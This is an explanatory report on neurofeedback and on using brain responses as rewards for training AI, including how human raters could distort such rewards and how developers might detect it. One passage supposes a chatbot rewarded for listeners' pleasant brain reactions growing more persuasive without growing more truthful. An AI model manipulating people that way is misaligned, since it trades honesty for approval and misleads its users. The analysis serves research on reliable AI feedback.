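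According to the University of Rochester's *Sculpting the brain (without chisel or scalpel)*, people in the scanner saw a wobbling shape and had to "generate a mental state" that would steady it. The researchers did not tell them how. The shape wobbled less when the person's brain activity moved closer to the pattern for a strong member of the chosen category. People could earn a sizeable bonus over six daily sessions.

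AZoLifeSciences' *Molding the Mind* (2024) reports that the activity patterns for the two categories became less alike in higher visual areas. People also became better at telling shapes apart across the trained boundary than across untrained ones. Those whose brain patterns changed more tended to change more in their judgements. The effect varied between people, and the John Templeton Foundation's *Sculpting Minds from the Neurons Up* describes it as present in most.

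The participants were unaware of the categories but knew they were controlling the wobble. They also looked at the shapes during training, so they had more information than Shibata's participants, who saw no patches. The result probably does not contradict the limits found in monkeys, because the training may only have exaggerated differences the brain already registered between the shapes.

### Hiding the training itself

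In *Covert neurofeedback without awareness shapes cortical network spontaneous connectivity*, Ramot, Grossman and colleagues (2016) gave 16 people neurofeedback without their knowledge, telling them that the study would map the brain's responses to reward. The participants lay in the dark with their eyes closed and heard pleasant sounds, which earned them money, and unpleasant ones, which cost them money. They pressed a different button for each kind.

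In reality, a program compared activity in two visual areas every two seconds, one that responds strongly to faces and one that responds strongly to places. For some people, the pleasant sound played when the face area was clearly more active, and the unpleasant sound played when the place area was. For the others, the rule was reversed. People heard about 100 sounds in each ten-minute run and completed five runs a day for five days.

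Afterwards, 11 people said they thought the sounds were random. Four thought the sounds might depend on their mood or how fast they pressed the buttons, and one suspected some kind of neurofeedback. When the researchers revealed the truth and offered five possible kinds of brain activity, people did no better than chance at picking the right one.

Ten of the 16 participants earned more pleasant than unpleasant sounds, and Ramot and colleagues called them successful. If each participant had an even chance of success, ten or more would succeed about 23% of the time. The researchers acknowledged that the number was not significant in itself. Performance also did not improve significantly from day to day.

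Their main evidence comes from rest scans before and after each day's training. Between the two scans, the balance of activity shifted towards the rewarded area in the ten successful people (p < 0.015), but not significantly in the other six. The researchers picked out the successful people by their training scores, not their rest scans, so the selection is less circular than in the gamma and pain experiment. But a slow drift during the session could have raised the training scores and shifted the balance in the later rest scan without any learning.

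Ramot and colleagues also reversed the rule on the fourth day for six people, four of whom had been successful. If those four had simply had one area that was naturally more active, their good scores should have become equally bad. Instead, their scores fell to slightly below an even balance. This is evidence against a fixed difference between the areas, but four people are too few to settle the question. The researchers described the changes as "very mild and transient" in the Weizmann Institute's *Learning without One's Knowledge*.

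*Direct modulation of aberrant brain network connectivity through real-time neurofeedback* (2017) describes a later experiment in which Ramot and colleagues covertly trained connectivity between three brain regions in autistic people. Connectivity changed in the desired direction in 15 of 17 participants, and the researchers found no sign that the change faded, even though some follow-ups took place a year later. A control group did not show these changes, and changes in connectivity at rest correlated with changes in behaviour. However, breathing distorted connectivity measurements in the experiment by Weiss and colleagues, and people who do not know about the training could learn to breathe differently without realising it.

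There is also some evidence from EEG. In *Modulation of Intrinsic Brain Connectivity by Implicit Electroencephalographic Neurofeedback* (2020), 52 people watched a moving rocket for one session. Its speed depended on either very slow changes in their EEG or a sham signal. Brain scans before and after the session showed that real feedback increased connectivity between several networks. This shows an effect on the brain but doesn't prove that people learned to control the rocket.

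### Steering a cursor without knowing it

Sometimes the computer does the learning. In *Neuroadaptive technology enables implicit cursor control based on medial prefrontal cortex activity* (Zander, Krol and colleagues, 2016), 19 people watched a cursor jump around a grid with a target in one corner. After each jump, they pressed a button to indicate whether the move was acceptable for reaching the target, but the buttons had no effect on the cursor.

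For the first 600 jumps, the cursor moved at random. The researchers used the EEG from these jumps to train a decoder for each person to distinguish moves straight towards the target from moves away from it. Sixteen people then continued with a cursor that responded to the decoder. The program made the cursor more likely to repeat a direction if the person's brain response indicated a good move, and less likely if it indicated a bad one.

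| Cursor | Typical moves to target, 4 × 4 grid | Typical moves to target, 6 × 6 grid |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 27 | 90 |
| Guided by brain responses | 13 | 23 |
| Simulated perfect feedback | 10 | 14 |

People did not know they were influencing the cursor, yet it reached the target almost as quickly as with perfect feedback. This did not require them to learn anything. The decoder stayed the same after the first 600 jumps, and the program adjusted only how it selected the cursor's direction.

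The main article reports no test of whether people's brain responses changed over the session, so the experiment is not evidence of covert learning. The setup could in principle have trained them, because a response that the decoder classified as approval led to more moves in the same direction. But each person had only 240 moves with the responsive cursor, and Zander and colleagues mentioned no payment for reaching the target quickly.

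### Conditions for covert learning

In the experiments with the best evidence of covert learning, the feedback depended on the person's own signal, arrived within seconds, came many times, and brought something worth having, such as money or silence. None of the experiments removed these conditions one at a time, so we do not know which are essential. The introduction to a 2024 research collection, *Neurofeedback: new territories and neurocognitive mechanisms of endogenous neuromodulation*, still describes the mechanism of neurofeedback as an open question.

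The effects were specific, which is the best evidence that the feedback must depend on the signal. Shibata's participants improved only at the target tilt, although they had practised all three tilts equally in the tests.

The delay may explain the weak results of Ramot's first experiment. Each sound reflected brain activity from four to six seconds earlier, and other sounds could play in between. Ramot and colleagues considered this a major limitation. Decoded neurofeedback has a similar delay, but it divides the session into separate trials and gives one score for each, so it is easier to link a score to the right mental activity. EEG has no such built-in delay.

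More practice also seems to help. The six people who trained for ten days in Shibata's experiment improved more than the four who trained for five. Across all ten people, improvement correlated strongly with the total amount of target-like activity they had produced (r = 0.87), but a group this small gives only a rough estimate.

The importance of the reward is less certain because none of these experiments compared people who had something to gain with people who did not. Knowing the goal is apparently unnecessary, and it may have hindered the two people in Hefferline's experiment who kept twitching their thumbs on purpose. But the three who knew the goal and could see their own signal did best.

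## Error and reward responses as feedback for training AI

Developers who want to train AI systems on brain activity have mostly chosen the brain's responses to errors and rewards, because these seem to reflect a person's judgement of what happened. For example, someone who watches a robot reach for the wrong object produces an error-related potential even if nobody asks them to judge the robot's action. The reliability of these responses as feedback depends partly on how easily people can change them.

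People working on AI safety were discussing brain recordings as training data by 2021. A rater's "yes" or "no" gives a program very little information, whereas a recording might show how strongly the rater approves, or whether they also found an answer funny or distasteful. It was unclear then whether this would be much better than asking for a score from 1 to 10.

Sixteen researchers and specialists met for two hours in January 2023 to discuss whether neurotechnology could help align AI with human values. *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* lists brain-based reward signals as one of six groups of ideas, alongside more distant ones such as emulating whole brains in software. In one version, many people would wear devices that measured their well-being. In another, an AI would present possible actions and learn from people's live reactions. The participants expected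 the most useful approaches to be the least feasible and the slowest to develop, and worried that the hardware might arrive too late.

### A robot arm trained on error responses

The robot arm from the first section shows how such a system can work. Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, describe a simulated arm that had to pick up a red can and carry it to a marked spot without hitting a lemon, a cereal box, a bottle or some bread. Their program turned EEG into reward in four steps:

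1. It took a two-second stretch of EEG from 32 electrodes, timed to the moment when a person saw what a robot had done, and kept only the frequencies from 1 to 20 Hz.
2. A small neural network called EEGNet estimated p, the probability that this stretch contained an error-related potential.
3. The program calculated the neural reward as 1 − p.
4. It multiplied the neural reward by a weight and combined it with the task reward, which consisted of a bonus for success and a penalty for collisions.

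With a weight of 0.1, a movement that probably looked fine (p = 0.2) earns an extra 0.08, and one that probably looked wrong (p = 0.9) earns 0.01.

The arm learned by trying movements and repeating those that brought more reward. The task reward alone is "sparse" because an untrained arm almost never gets the can to the right place, so it has almost no successes to learn from. A neural reward arrives continuously and can in principle indicate whether the arm is getting closer to the goal.

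Kim and colleagues compared three ways of rewarding the arm. The engineered reward in the table gave extra points for staying close to an ideal path, which a programmer had to define in advance. The figures are the share of attempts in which the arm completed the task.

| Reward | Early in training | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Task reward and neural reward | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
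| Task reward and engineered reward | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.54 |

They called the last two rows comparable, although the arm with the neural reward succeeded about a quarter less often. Results also varied greatly late in training, with a standard deviation of 0.39 for the neural reward and 0.45 for the engineered one, so some arms must have succeeded most of the time and others hardly at all.

The decoder was right about 70% to 90% of the time for most people, even though it had learned only from other people's recordings. A simplified calculation shows why this accuracy can be enough for training. Suppose the decoder labels each movement "error" or "no error" and is right with probability a. A good movement then earns an average reward of a and a bad one earns 1 − a, a gap of 2a − 1. The gap is 0.6 if the decoder is right 80% of the time and 0.4 if it is right 70% of the time. A less accurate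 decoder slows learning, but good movements still earn more on average as long as a is above 0.5.

This works only for random mistakes. If a person's brain response were consistently wrong for one kind of movement, more training would reinforce the wrong preference in the arm.

### Nobody was watching the arm

The EEG came from a public dataset, recorded for a 2019 study by Ehrlich and Cheng, in which 12 people watched a real robot make mistakes. Kim and colleagues replayed these recordings to the decoder while the simulated arm trained. Because the 12 people never saw the simulated arm, they could not react to it, get used to it or try to steer it, so the experiment cannot show whether a rater would game the system or be trained by it.

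The replay also makes it hard to say what the arm learned from. For the neural reward to help, a recording of someone noticing an error has to follow a bad movement. The article describes the recordings as "time-aligned" but does not explain how the program chose one for each movement. If the program scored the movement and then picked a recording to match, the EEG only added realistic noise to that score. If it played the recordings in a fixed order, the neural reward was unrelated to the arm's movements. Training another arm on shuffled recordings would have helped to settle this, but the article reports no such test.

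A follow-up has the same gap. Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, again used a public dataset of 12 people who had watched robot actions, and say that the program streamed the recordings "sequentially". They changed the formula to

total reward = task reward + α × (0.5 − p)

so that a probable error now costs the arm something. Under the old formula, even the worst movement only failed to earn a bonus. Without the neural reward, the arm succeeded in 22% of attempts. With a weight α of 0.3 it succeeded in 37%, but with 0.5 in only 14%. At the highest weight it also had the fewest collisions on average, and Kim and colleagues suggested that it had become too cautious to finish the job.

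The heaviest weight, 0.7, had given the best results in the first experiment. The contradiction may be due to the different formulas and training times, or to chance, since the success rates in the follow-up had standard deviations of 0.32 to 0.45.

Zander's cursor, described in the previous section, is better evidence that error responses can guide a machine, because it reacted to people's brain activity as they watched it. But its task was far simpler than moving an arm around a cluttered table.

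### Blood flow, film reviews and braking cars

Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, tried the same idea with fNIRS recordings from the front of the brain, in a framework they call NEURO-LOOP. Twenty-five people watched or controlled a robot arm, a landing spacecraft and a bird flying between pipes. In the watching tasks, a competent program was in control and began to fail at an unpredictable point. The researchers trained decoders to tell good performance from bad using five to seven seconds of fNIRS data at a time.

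The decoders averaged an F1 score, which accounts for both missed failures and false alarms, of 0.67 when distinguishing two levels of performance, where guessing gives 0.50. When they had to distinguish good, mediocre and terrible performance, the average was 0.46, against 0.33 for guessing. These decoders had been trained on other data from the same people. For a new person, the two-level scores fell to between 0.44 and 0.54, and some training on that person's data raised them only to between 0.52 and 0.57. With these scores, a developer could not simply give the headband to a new rater. The study did not use the decoders to train a robot.

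In *Cognitive Feedback*, Harada and Oseki (2025) applied brain data to a language model. They also used existing recordings, from 12 people who had read about 400 sentences from film reviews and judged whether each was positive, negative or neutral. The decoder received the text and the reader's EEG for every word, and had to score positive sentences higher than neutral or negative ones.

| What the decoder received | Correct choices |
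|---|---|
| Text only | 79.3% |
| Text and EEG | 82.9% |
| Text and random noise | 75.4% |

Harada and Oseki used the decoder's choices to train a small language model, GPT-2-large, to write positive film reviews. It did about as well as a model trained on people's explicit ratings. Even when the researchers gave it the opening of a scathing review, it often switched halfway through and ended with praise.

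The EEG probably contributed little to this result, because the decoder was right 79.3% of the time without it. The readers never said which sentences they preferred, and positive sentences were simply treated as preferred over the others. The EEG therefore at most helped to show what the readers understood, and a person can understand that a review is positive and still think it is nonsense. Because the EEG adds so little, a rater would have little influence on this reward, whether responding honestly or trying to distort it.

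*VLFEEDBACK-EEG* uses a setup closer to how developers collect feedback. Researchers recorded EEG from 21 people as they compared pairs of answers from AI systems that can interpret images. The recordings contained some information about which answer people preferred, and they were more useful than random noise. But adding them to existing reward models, the programs that predict human judgements, did not improve the models' predictions.

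*Neuro Cognitive Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a more favourable result. It trained a simulated driver to brake in emergencies, using rewards from a model that estimates people's brain responses. This driver did better on every measure than one trained on people's stated preferences. With such a model, people do not need to wear electrodes throughout training, so nobody could fake a response while the driver is being trained. But any false responses in the recordings used to build the model would still affect its estimates.

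Some developers also hope to use EEG in conversation. A recording could show how a listener reacts while a chatbot is still talking, and a chatbot trained on such reactions might retain what it learned after the listener takes the headset off. This is still a hypothesis. A chatbot rewarded for pleasant reactions might also become more persuasive without becoming more truthful.

### Two seconds is a long time

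Kim and colleagues describe error-related potentials as "spontaneously elicited when a human detects erroneous robot actions". This is a fair description of how the response begins, but it does not mean people cannot change it.

The decoder also uses more than the beginning of the response. The feedback-related negativity ends after about 400 milliseconds and the P300 after about 800, but EEGNet received two seconds of data and could use any difference in them between errors and correct movements. In the P300 experiments described earlier, innocent students pressed a button about half a second after seeing a word. A rater who can respond that quickly has time within the two seconds to start thinking about something else, or to blink. The 1–20 Hz filter would let the blink through, and the article describes no separate correction for it. With fNIRS windows of five to seven seconds, a rater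 has even more time.

A decoder limited to the first 400 milliseconds would give people less opportunity to change the signal deliberately, but it would probably also be less accurate because it would have less data.

### Turning the response up and down

The most direct test of whether people can change their response to negative feedback is an fMRI experiment by Shane and Weywadt (2014), *Voluntary Modulation of Anterior Cingulate Response to Negative Feedback*. They recruited 18 people and excluded one whose answers were too inaccurate. Participants had to press a button exactly one second after an asterisk disappeared from a screen. They then saw a plus sign if their timing was close enough, a minus sign if it was not, or an uninformative question mark. The program kept adjusting the allowed error so that everyone failed about half the time.

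In the first two runs, participants only did the task. In the other four, the researchers asked them to "try to increase" their brain's response to negative feedback (two runs) or to decrease it (two runs). Nobody told them how, and they could not see their brain activity.

Shane and Weywadt focused mainly on the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex and the adjacent medial frontal cortex, the likely sources of the feedback-related negativity. When people tried to increase their response, activity after a minus sign rose significantly in both regions. When they tried to decrease it, activity in the cingulate region fell, though the researchers described this only as a trend. Activity in the medial frontal cortex tended to rise even when people tried to decrease their response.

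They suggested that the medial frontal cortex was also responding to the effort of control. If so, trying to reduce the response is partly self-defeating, because the effort produces activity in much the same place. This could be a bigger problem in EEG, where a scalp electrode cannot easily separate activity from two neighbouring regions.

The runs without special instructions always came first, so practice or tiredness may have affected comparisons with them. The order of the increase and decrease runs varied, so this problem does not affect the comparison between those two. Both regions were clearly more active when people tried to increase their response than when they tried to decrease it.

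It is less certain which part of the response changed, because the BOLD signal is too slow to distinguish a stronger reaction in the first 400 milliseconds from a moment spent dwelling on the failure. An EEG decoder that used only the early wave might have detected no change.

When people tried to increase the response, they also adjusted their next attempt more than usual after a minus sign, so they seem to have taken the feedback more seriously. Trying to decrease the response had no such effect. This suggests that people trying to increase it did more than add an unrelated signal, as a thief does by biting the tongue. They may have made themselves care more about being wrong. If so, the response was real but no longer showed how much they would normally have cared.

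### Thinking like a trader

People can also change how they respond to an outcome by thinking about it differently, which psychologists call reappraisal. In *Cognitive Strategies Regulate Fictive, but not Reward Prediction Error Signals in a Sequential Investment Task*, Gu, Kirk and colleagues (2013) scanned 63 people while they invested money in 20 historical stock markets. In half of the markets, participants were told to treat every decision as important. In the other half, they were told to think like professional traders, who win some and lose some and care only about the final total.

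The experiment separated two kinds of response. The missed gain, which the researchers call a fictive error, is the amount a person could have earned by investing everything, minus the amount they earned. If the market rises by 10% and someone has invested 40% of their money, they gain 4% and miss another 6%. The reward prediction error, which is the surprise in the learning formula described earlier, is the reward a person gets minus the reward they expected.

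Many theories of learning treat reward prediction error as the brain's basic teaching signal. It would be an attractive neural reward for training AI because it shows whether something went better or worse than a person expected.

When people were instructed to think like a trader, missed gains no longer had a significant influence on how much they invested next. Activity related to missed gains also fell in the left anterior insula, a region involved in feelings, and showed a similar but not significant pattern in the striatum. Reward prediction errors influenced investments about as much as before, and activity related to them did not change significantly in any of the regions the researchers had selected.

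This seems encouraging for anyone who wants a reward signal that people cannot change, but the evidence is limited. The instructions told people to stop worrying about single results, not to change a prediction error. The researchers also had to estimate people's expectations from the amount they invested, which is a rough measure because a cautious person may expect a gain and still invest little.

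Gu and colleagues mention an earlier study in which people did change their reward prediction errors, by distancing themselves from the outcome. Their own data also contained an exception, since the trader instructions reduced the related activity in the insula among 29 people whose investments seemed to depend more on prediction errors. They identified this group after the experiment, so the finding needs repeating. Still, the safest reading is that distancing changed the signal, while the trader instructions did not change it overall. Reward-system neurofeedback, described earlier, may be another way to change such signals.

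### Feedback from a fake lie detector

*The effect of mental countermeasures on a novel brain‐based feedback concealed information test* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) seems at first to show that responses to feedback resist countermeasures. In the experiment, 60 people stole a ring and 30 innocent people walked around the same room. Everyone then saw the names of six objects, one at a time, and pressed a button to say whether they recognised each. The thieves had to deny recognising the ring.

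After each answer, a star appeared while a lie detector supposedly analysed the person's EEG. The screen then showed "+4" for an apparent truth or "−2" for an apparent lie, but the verdicts for the ring and the four irrelevant objects were random. This let the researchers detect a thief in two ways, from the P300 to the word "ring" and from the response to the verdict on it, since a thief should care more about that verdict than about the one on a watch or a necklace.

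Half of the thieves used a familiar countermeasure, silently thinking of their first name when they saw one irrelevant object and their last name when they saw another.

| Group | P300 to the ring | P300 to irrelevant objects | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thieves, no countermeasure | 10.65 µV | 4.57 µV | 6.08 µV |
| Thieves, countermeasure | 8.23 µV | 5.53 µV | 2.70 µV |
| Innocent | 4.98 µV | 4.75 µV | 0.23 µV |

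The countermeasure removed more than half the difference in the P300 to the objects, which made that P300 less useful for detecting thieves. The responses to the verdicts were as useful as before, and the P300 to the verdict still gave an area under the curve of 0.86.

But the thieves had not tried to change their responses to the verdicts. They had learned to give meaning to two of the objects, and had finished doing so by the time a verdict appeared more than three seconds later. The experiment shows that a trick aimed at one response does not necessarily affect another. A different experiment would have to test what happens when people try to change their responses to the feedback, for instance by thinking of their own name whenever they see a verdict on a necklace.

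There is also reason to think that they might succeed. According to Zheng and colleagues, an earlier experiment by Sai and colleagues found that the verdicts produced this pattern only in people who intended to conceal something. In everyone else, the response was no different whether the verdict concerned the probe or an irrelevant object. The response therefore depends on what a person is trying to achieve. Raters on a long shift may not care much to begin with, so they could find it easier to stop caring than a murder suspect would during a lie detector test.

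### Expectation and boredom

People's expectations also affect these responses. Shane and Weywadt cite evidence that the brain reacts less to bad feedback when a person expects it, and they included the question marks partly to control for this. The reward prediction error also depends on expectation, by definition. Suppose a rater privately values an AI's answer at 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the rater expected 0.8, the prediction error is −0.5. If a run of poor answers has lowered the expectation to 0.4, the error for the same answer is only −0.1.

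A rater could shrink their error response on purpose by assuming that every answer will be terrible. The response could also shrink in an honest rater who has got used to a bad system. In either case, a reward of 1 − p would rise without any improvement in the AI.

People also differ in how strongly they react to errors. Shane and Weywadt cite studies that found stronger responses in anxious people, and weaker ones in people with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder or substance abuse disorders. A developer who compared raw responses between raters might mistake an anxious rater for a strict one.

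The evidence on attention is less direct. People in the NEURO-LOOP experiment called watching the spacecraft and the bird "boring", and Santaniello and colleagues suspected that this had weakened the signal. For the bird, the decoder's score for telling three levels of performance apart was 0.35 when people watched and 0.51 when they played. But its scores for telling only good from bad performance were almost the same, at 0.67 and 0.66. The decoder may also have picked up some of the hand movement and extra effort that playing involves.

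No one in these experiments risked losing a job over a brain response. Shane and Weywadt asked people to try for about 40 minutes at most, without a display, so we can learn little from their results about what a well-paid person could do after weeks of practice with one.

### Easier to add disapproval than to remove it

Strengthening the response to a bad outcome is the easiest of the changes that researchers have tested directly. People did it in their first session, without a strategy or a display. Weakening the response on command seems harder, at least partly because the effort creates its own activity. People in the polygraph and P300 experiments also found it easier to add a response than to suppress one.

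Responses that depend on how a person interprets an outcome, such as the reaction to a missed gain, are also fairly easy to change. The hardest part to change is probably the first few hundred milliseconds of the reaction to an unexpected error that the person notices. This judgement is based more on how these responses work than on experiments, because the fMRI studies could not isolate this early part and the thieves in Zheng's study did not try to change it.

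If this is right, a rater who keeps watching can fake disapproval more easily than approval. But a rater who wants to approve of everything may only need to stop paying attention, because an inattentive person does not notice errors and a formula like 1 − p treats the absence of an error response as approval. Unless the decoder can recognise inattention, the arm could knock over the cereal box and still receive full reward.

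## How a rater could distort a neural reward, and how it could be caught

No published experiment appears to have tested raters who try to game a neural reward. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (Poole and Lee, 2021) reviews attempts to train robots and game-playing programs on people's brain responses. Its list of open problems includes drifting signals, scarce data and overly simple test tasks, but not raters who distort the signal on purpose. To estimate what such a rater could achieve, we currently have to rely on experiments on related tests, arithmetic, and evidence of how people have treated other measurements that affected their pay.

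### How a rater differs from a suspect

| | Polygraph examinee | Paid rater |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | Strong, with one verdict at stake | Usually weak, but stronger with a bonus or a wish to shape the AI |
| Knowledge of the scoring rule | Must tell comparison questions from relevant ones | Needs to know only which behaviour to penalise |
| Sight of the result | Does not see the chart | May see a score, or see the AI change |
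| Number of trials | About 30 to 60 questions | Hundreds or thousands |
| Training | Usually none | Practises daily as part of the job |

The main point in the developer's favour is that most raters probably want to finish their shift and get paid, so laziness is more likely than sabotage. But some may care what the AI learns. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of people who misreport their preferences so that a chatbot repeats narratives they favour.

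In most other respects, the rater is better placed than the suspect. A guilty suspect has to reverse a whole pattern of responses in one session, while each of a rater's trials produces a separate reward. The rater can therefore shift the average even after failing on most trials, and can try again the next day. There may also be many more trials. Poole and Lee mention a well-known method in which people compared pairs of short video clips by pressing buttons, and some games needed about 5,500 comparisons.

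### Honest responses to a false goal

A rater may not need to fake a brain response to distort the reward. In an experiment by Luo and colleagues that Poole and Lee describe, people watched two clips of a simulated robot and silently decided which was better. A program then picked one of the clips at random. If it picked the clip the person had not chosen, the person should have produced an error-related potential. A decoder detected these potentials with an average accuracy of 67%.

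A rater who wants the worse clip to win could decide in advance to treat it as the right answer. When the program picks the better clip, the rater's brain then produces a real error response. The rater has not suppressed anything, and there is no muscle tension or held breath for a sensor to detect.

Another experiment in the review shows that people's error responses can depend on an arbitrary goal. A robot arm had to learn which action went with each hand gesture. Only the person watching knew the correct pairs, and the arm learned them from that person's error responses. If the person had memorised a different set of pairs, the arm would presumably have learned those instead.

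This method should work best where the right answer is a matter of choice. Someone who sees a robot knock over a cereal box may react to the collision regardless of the goal they have adopted. Nobody seems to have measured how completely a deliberately adopted goal can replace a person's ordinary judgement.

### How far the reward can move

Suppose the decoder flags bad behaviour as an error with probability a = 0.8 and good behaviour with probability b = 0.2. These are realistic values for the decoder Kim and colleagues used. If a flagged action earns 0 and an unflagged one earns 1, good behaviour earns a − b = 0.6 more on average than bad behaviour, as in the earlier calculation for the robot arm. The AI learns from this difference.

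Now suppose the rater produces the opposite response on a fraction q of all trials. The flag rates become

- bad behaviour: a(1 − q) + bq
- good behaviour: b(1 − q) + aq

and the gap between them is (a − b)(1 − 2q). If the rater can only add false error responses to good behaviour, the flag rate for bad behaviour stays at a, and the gap is (a − b)(1 − q).

| Share of trials distorted, q | Gap, opposite responses on all trials | Gap, false errors on good behaviour only |
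|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.7 | −0.24 | 0.18 |
| 1 | −0.60 | 0 |

If a rater can produce both kinds of false response, the AI learns to prefer bad behaviour once q exceeds one half. A rater who can only add error responses can make the reward useless but cannot reverse it. The previous section suggested that disapproval is easier to fake than approval, so the right-hand column is probably closer to what most raters could do by changing their responses directly. A rater who holds a false goal could in principle bring q close to 1 in the middle column.

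The claim that added responses never reverse the gap depends on the decoder flagging false error responses no more often than real ones. It might flag a blink or a jolt of imagined disgust more often than a real error response. If it flagged every false response, a rater who added one to more than three quarters of the good trials would reverse the gap.

A reward can become useless well before the gap reaches zero. When q is 0.3 and the rater distorts both kinds of trial, the decoder's effective accuracy falls from 80% to 62%. In a robot navigation experiment by Akinola and colleagues, which Poole and Lee also describe, brain feedback generally helped when the decoder was more than 65% accurate. Results were mixed below that and worst near 60%. Later methods worked at accuracies of 55 to 60%, partly by storing only feedback that a model of the person's judgements could predict with confidence.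 This filter removes random mistakes but would keep false feedback from a rater who lies consistently.

### Targeting a single behaviour

A rater with an agenda would do better to leave most of the reward alone. Suppose an AI can complete a task in two equally good ways, and the decoder would normally flag each of them 20% of the time. The rater adds a false error response to one of them on 30% of trials. Its flag rate rises to

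0.20 + 0.3 × (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.38

while the other stays at 0.20. The AI has no other reason to prefer either way, so this difference can decide which one it learns.

A developer who compares the two flag rates needs enough trials to tell the difference from chance. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the usual approximation gives

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.38 × 0.62) / 0.18² ≈ 96

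trials for each behaviour. That is affordable if a rater works through thousands of trials, but a patient rater can make detection much harder. With q = 0.1, the flag rate rises only to 0.26, and the developer needs about 770 trials per behaviour. The developer may also not know where to look. Comparing every pair among 20 equally good behaviours means 190 comparisons, and after a standard correction for that many tests, even the larger distortion takes about 250 trials per behaviour to detect.

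A significant difference also does not prove that anyone cheated, because an honest rater who dislikes one of the two behaviours would produce the same numbers. The developer therefore needs an independent reason to believe that the behaviours deserve equal rewards.

### When the job trains the rater

A rater can also distort the reward unintentionally. In the experiments on covert learning, people's signals changed when something they wanted repeatedly followed a particular brain response within seconds. Several designs for neural reward would create similar conditions.

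The most obvious way for raters to learn to control the signal is from a screen that shows them their decoded score, which is neurofeedback even if the developer doesn't call it that. A small score-based payment after each trial would work much like the green disc that earned Shibata's participants money. A monthly bonus comes too late for this kind of learning, but it gives raters a reason to experiment deliberately.

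An AI that changes while the rater watches also gives the rater feedback, even if the rater never sees a number. In an experiment by Ehrlich and Cheng, a robot secretly chose one of three objects, and the person guessed which one from the robot's gaze. A screen then showed whether the guess was right. If the decoder found an error response, the robot became less likely to look that way again. The robot was learning to communicate while the person was learning to read it, so a change in the person's responses could have affected what the robot did next.

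The effect on the reward depends on which responses the loop encourages. If the robot becomes more helpful when the rater's error responses are clear, the rater may learn to produce clearer ones, which would do no harm. But a bonus for high scores encourages weak error responses. Suppose half of an AI's actions are bad, so that the average reward is 0.50 with the flag rates above. If the rater gradually stops responding to errors and the flag rate for bad behaviour falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the average reward rises to 0.65. The AI appears to have improved, but its behaviour is the same, and the difference in reward between good and bad actions, which it learns from, has halved.

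Developers can break the loop by recording people first and training the AI later, as Kim and colleagues did with a robot arm and Harada and Oseki did with a language model. A developer who needs fresh judgements could collect them in batches, or have each rater watch a copy of the AI that learns from somebody else. Keeping the decoder fixed does not break the loop, and may even make the rater's learning easier, because the same brain response earns the same reward every day.

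### Step counters and school headbands

People have already gamed wearable devices whose readings affected their pay or status. Fortune (2016), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that people were attaching fitness trackers to dogs, power tools and ceiling fans to win office competitions. *Chinese workers docked pay for walking less than 6,000 steps a day* (Low) describes a property firm in Guangzhou that expected employees to walk 180,000 steps a month and deducted 0.01 yuan for each missing step. Some employees used a device that simulated walking.

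According to Sixth Tone's *The Gadget That Boosts Your Step Count While You Nap*, such devices cost between $3 and $9 and swung a phone to produce 6,000 to 7,000 steps an hour. One seller made more than 25,000 sales in 30 days. Buyers included students whose university required 10,000 steps a day, fans who wanted to promote an actress, and people collecting coupons.

These reports show that some people will cheat for very little, but not how many. A large field trial had different results. Aggarwal et al. (2023) enrolled 3,192 people with diabetes or high blood sugar in the Indian city of Coimbatore, and offered most of them phone credit, usually about 30 US cents, for each day they walked at least 10,000 steps. Participants reported their own steps, and the researchers checked the reports against the pedometers every two to three weeks.

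Misreporting was about as common among people who weren't rewarded for their steps as among people who were, so most of it was probably accidental. The researchers also made 835 unannounced visits, and in 99.6% of them people were not sharing their pedometers. Implausibly high step counts per minute were very rare.

The checks may have kept people honest, since the researchers warned and then suspended anyone who kept overreporting. The payments were also small, and the participants had a medical reason to walk. Still, the trial is good evidence that not everyone will game a paid measurement. It also resembles a job with supervised raters more closely than an office contest does.

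An EEG headset is harder to fool than a step counter, because attaching it to a ceiling fan would not produce plausible brain activity. The closest field evidence comes from *China's Efforts to Lead the Way in AI Start in Its Classrooms* (Wang, Shen and Tai, 2019), which describes a primary school in Jinhua, China, where pupils wore headbands with one electrode on the forehead and two behind the ears. Software turned the recordings into attention scores. At the start of a lesson, each pupil's score controlled a rocket in a race shown at the front of the class, and the teacher received scores throughout the lesson. One boy's parents sometimes made him face the wall when his reports showed low concentration.

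The arrangement combined a visible score, a competition and a punishment, which is everything a feedback loop needs. Wang and colleagues did not report any pupils faking attention, but a teacher said that children wearing the headbands felt monitored and answered much more loudly. Speaking loudly tenses facial muscles, which a forehead electrode can pick up, so a louder pupil's score could have changed for reasons unrelated to attention.

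The school stopped using the headbands after a public outcry. According to Zhuang, the manufacturer replied that it had designed them to improve concentration, not to monitor brain waves. If so, the headbands were training devices, and no one could tell from a rising score whether a pupil was paying more attention or had just become better at raising the score.

### Safeguards and the attacks they miss

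*Hidden scores and flat pay.* If the score is hidden and raters are paid by the hour, they have no display to watch and no financial reason to raise the score. These measures don't stop a rater who wants to influence the AI and can still see how it behaves. Raters on flat pay also lose no money by being lazy, which matters because a formula such as 1 − p treats a missing error response as approval. Poole and Lee point out that developers can instead treat it as no feedback. This avoids a false reward, but bad behaviour still goes unpenalised while the rater is inattentive. They also suggest recording where people look, which would help to catch a rater watching their phone but not one who looks at the robot while thinking about something else.

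Companies that hire online raters often check them by mixing in questions whose answers the company already knows. A developer could do the same with a robot by making it fail on purpose. Santaniello and colleagues already had the means to do this in the NEURO-LOOP experiment, where the program switched to poor actions in about 30% of episodes. They judged each action by comparing it with the choices of ten near-optimal programs.

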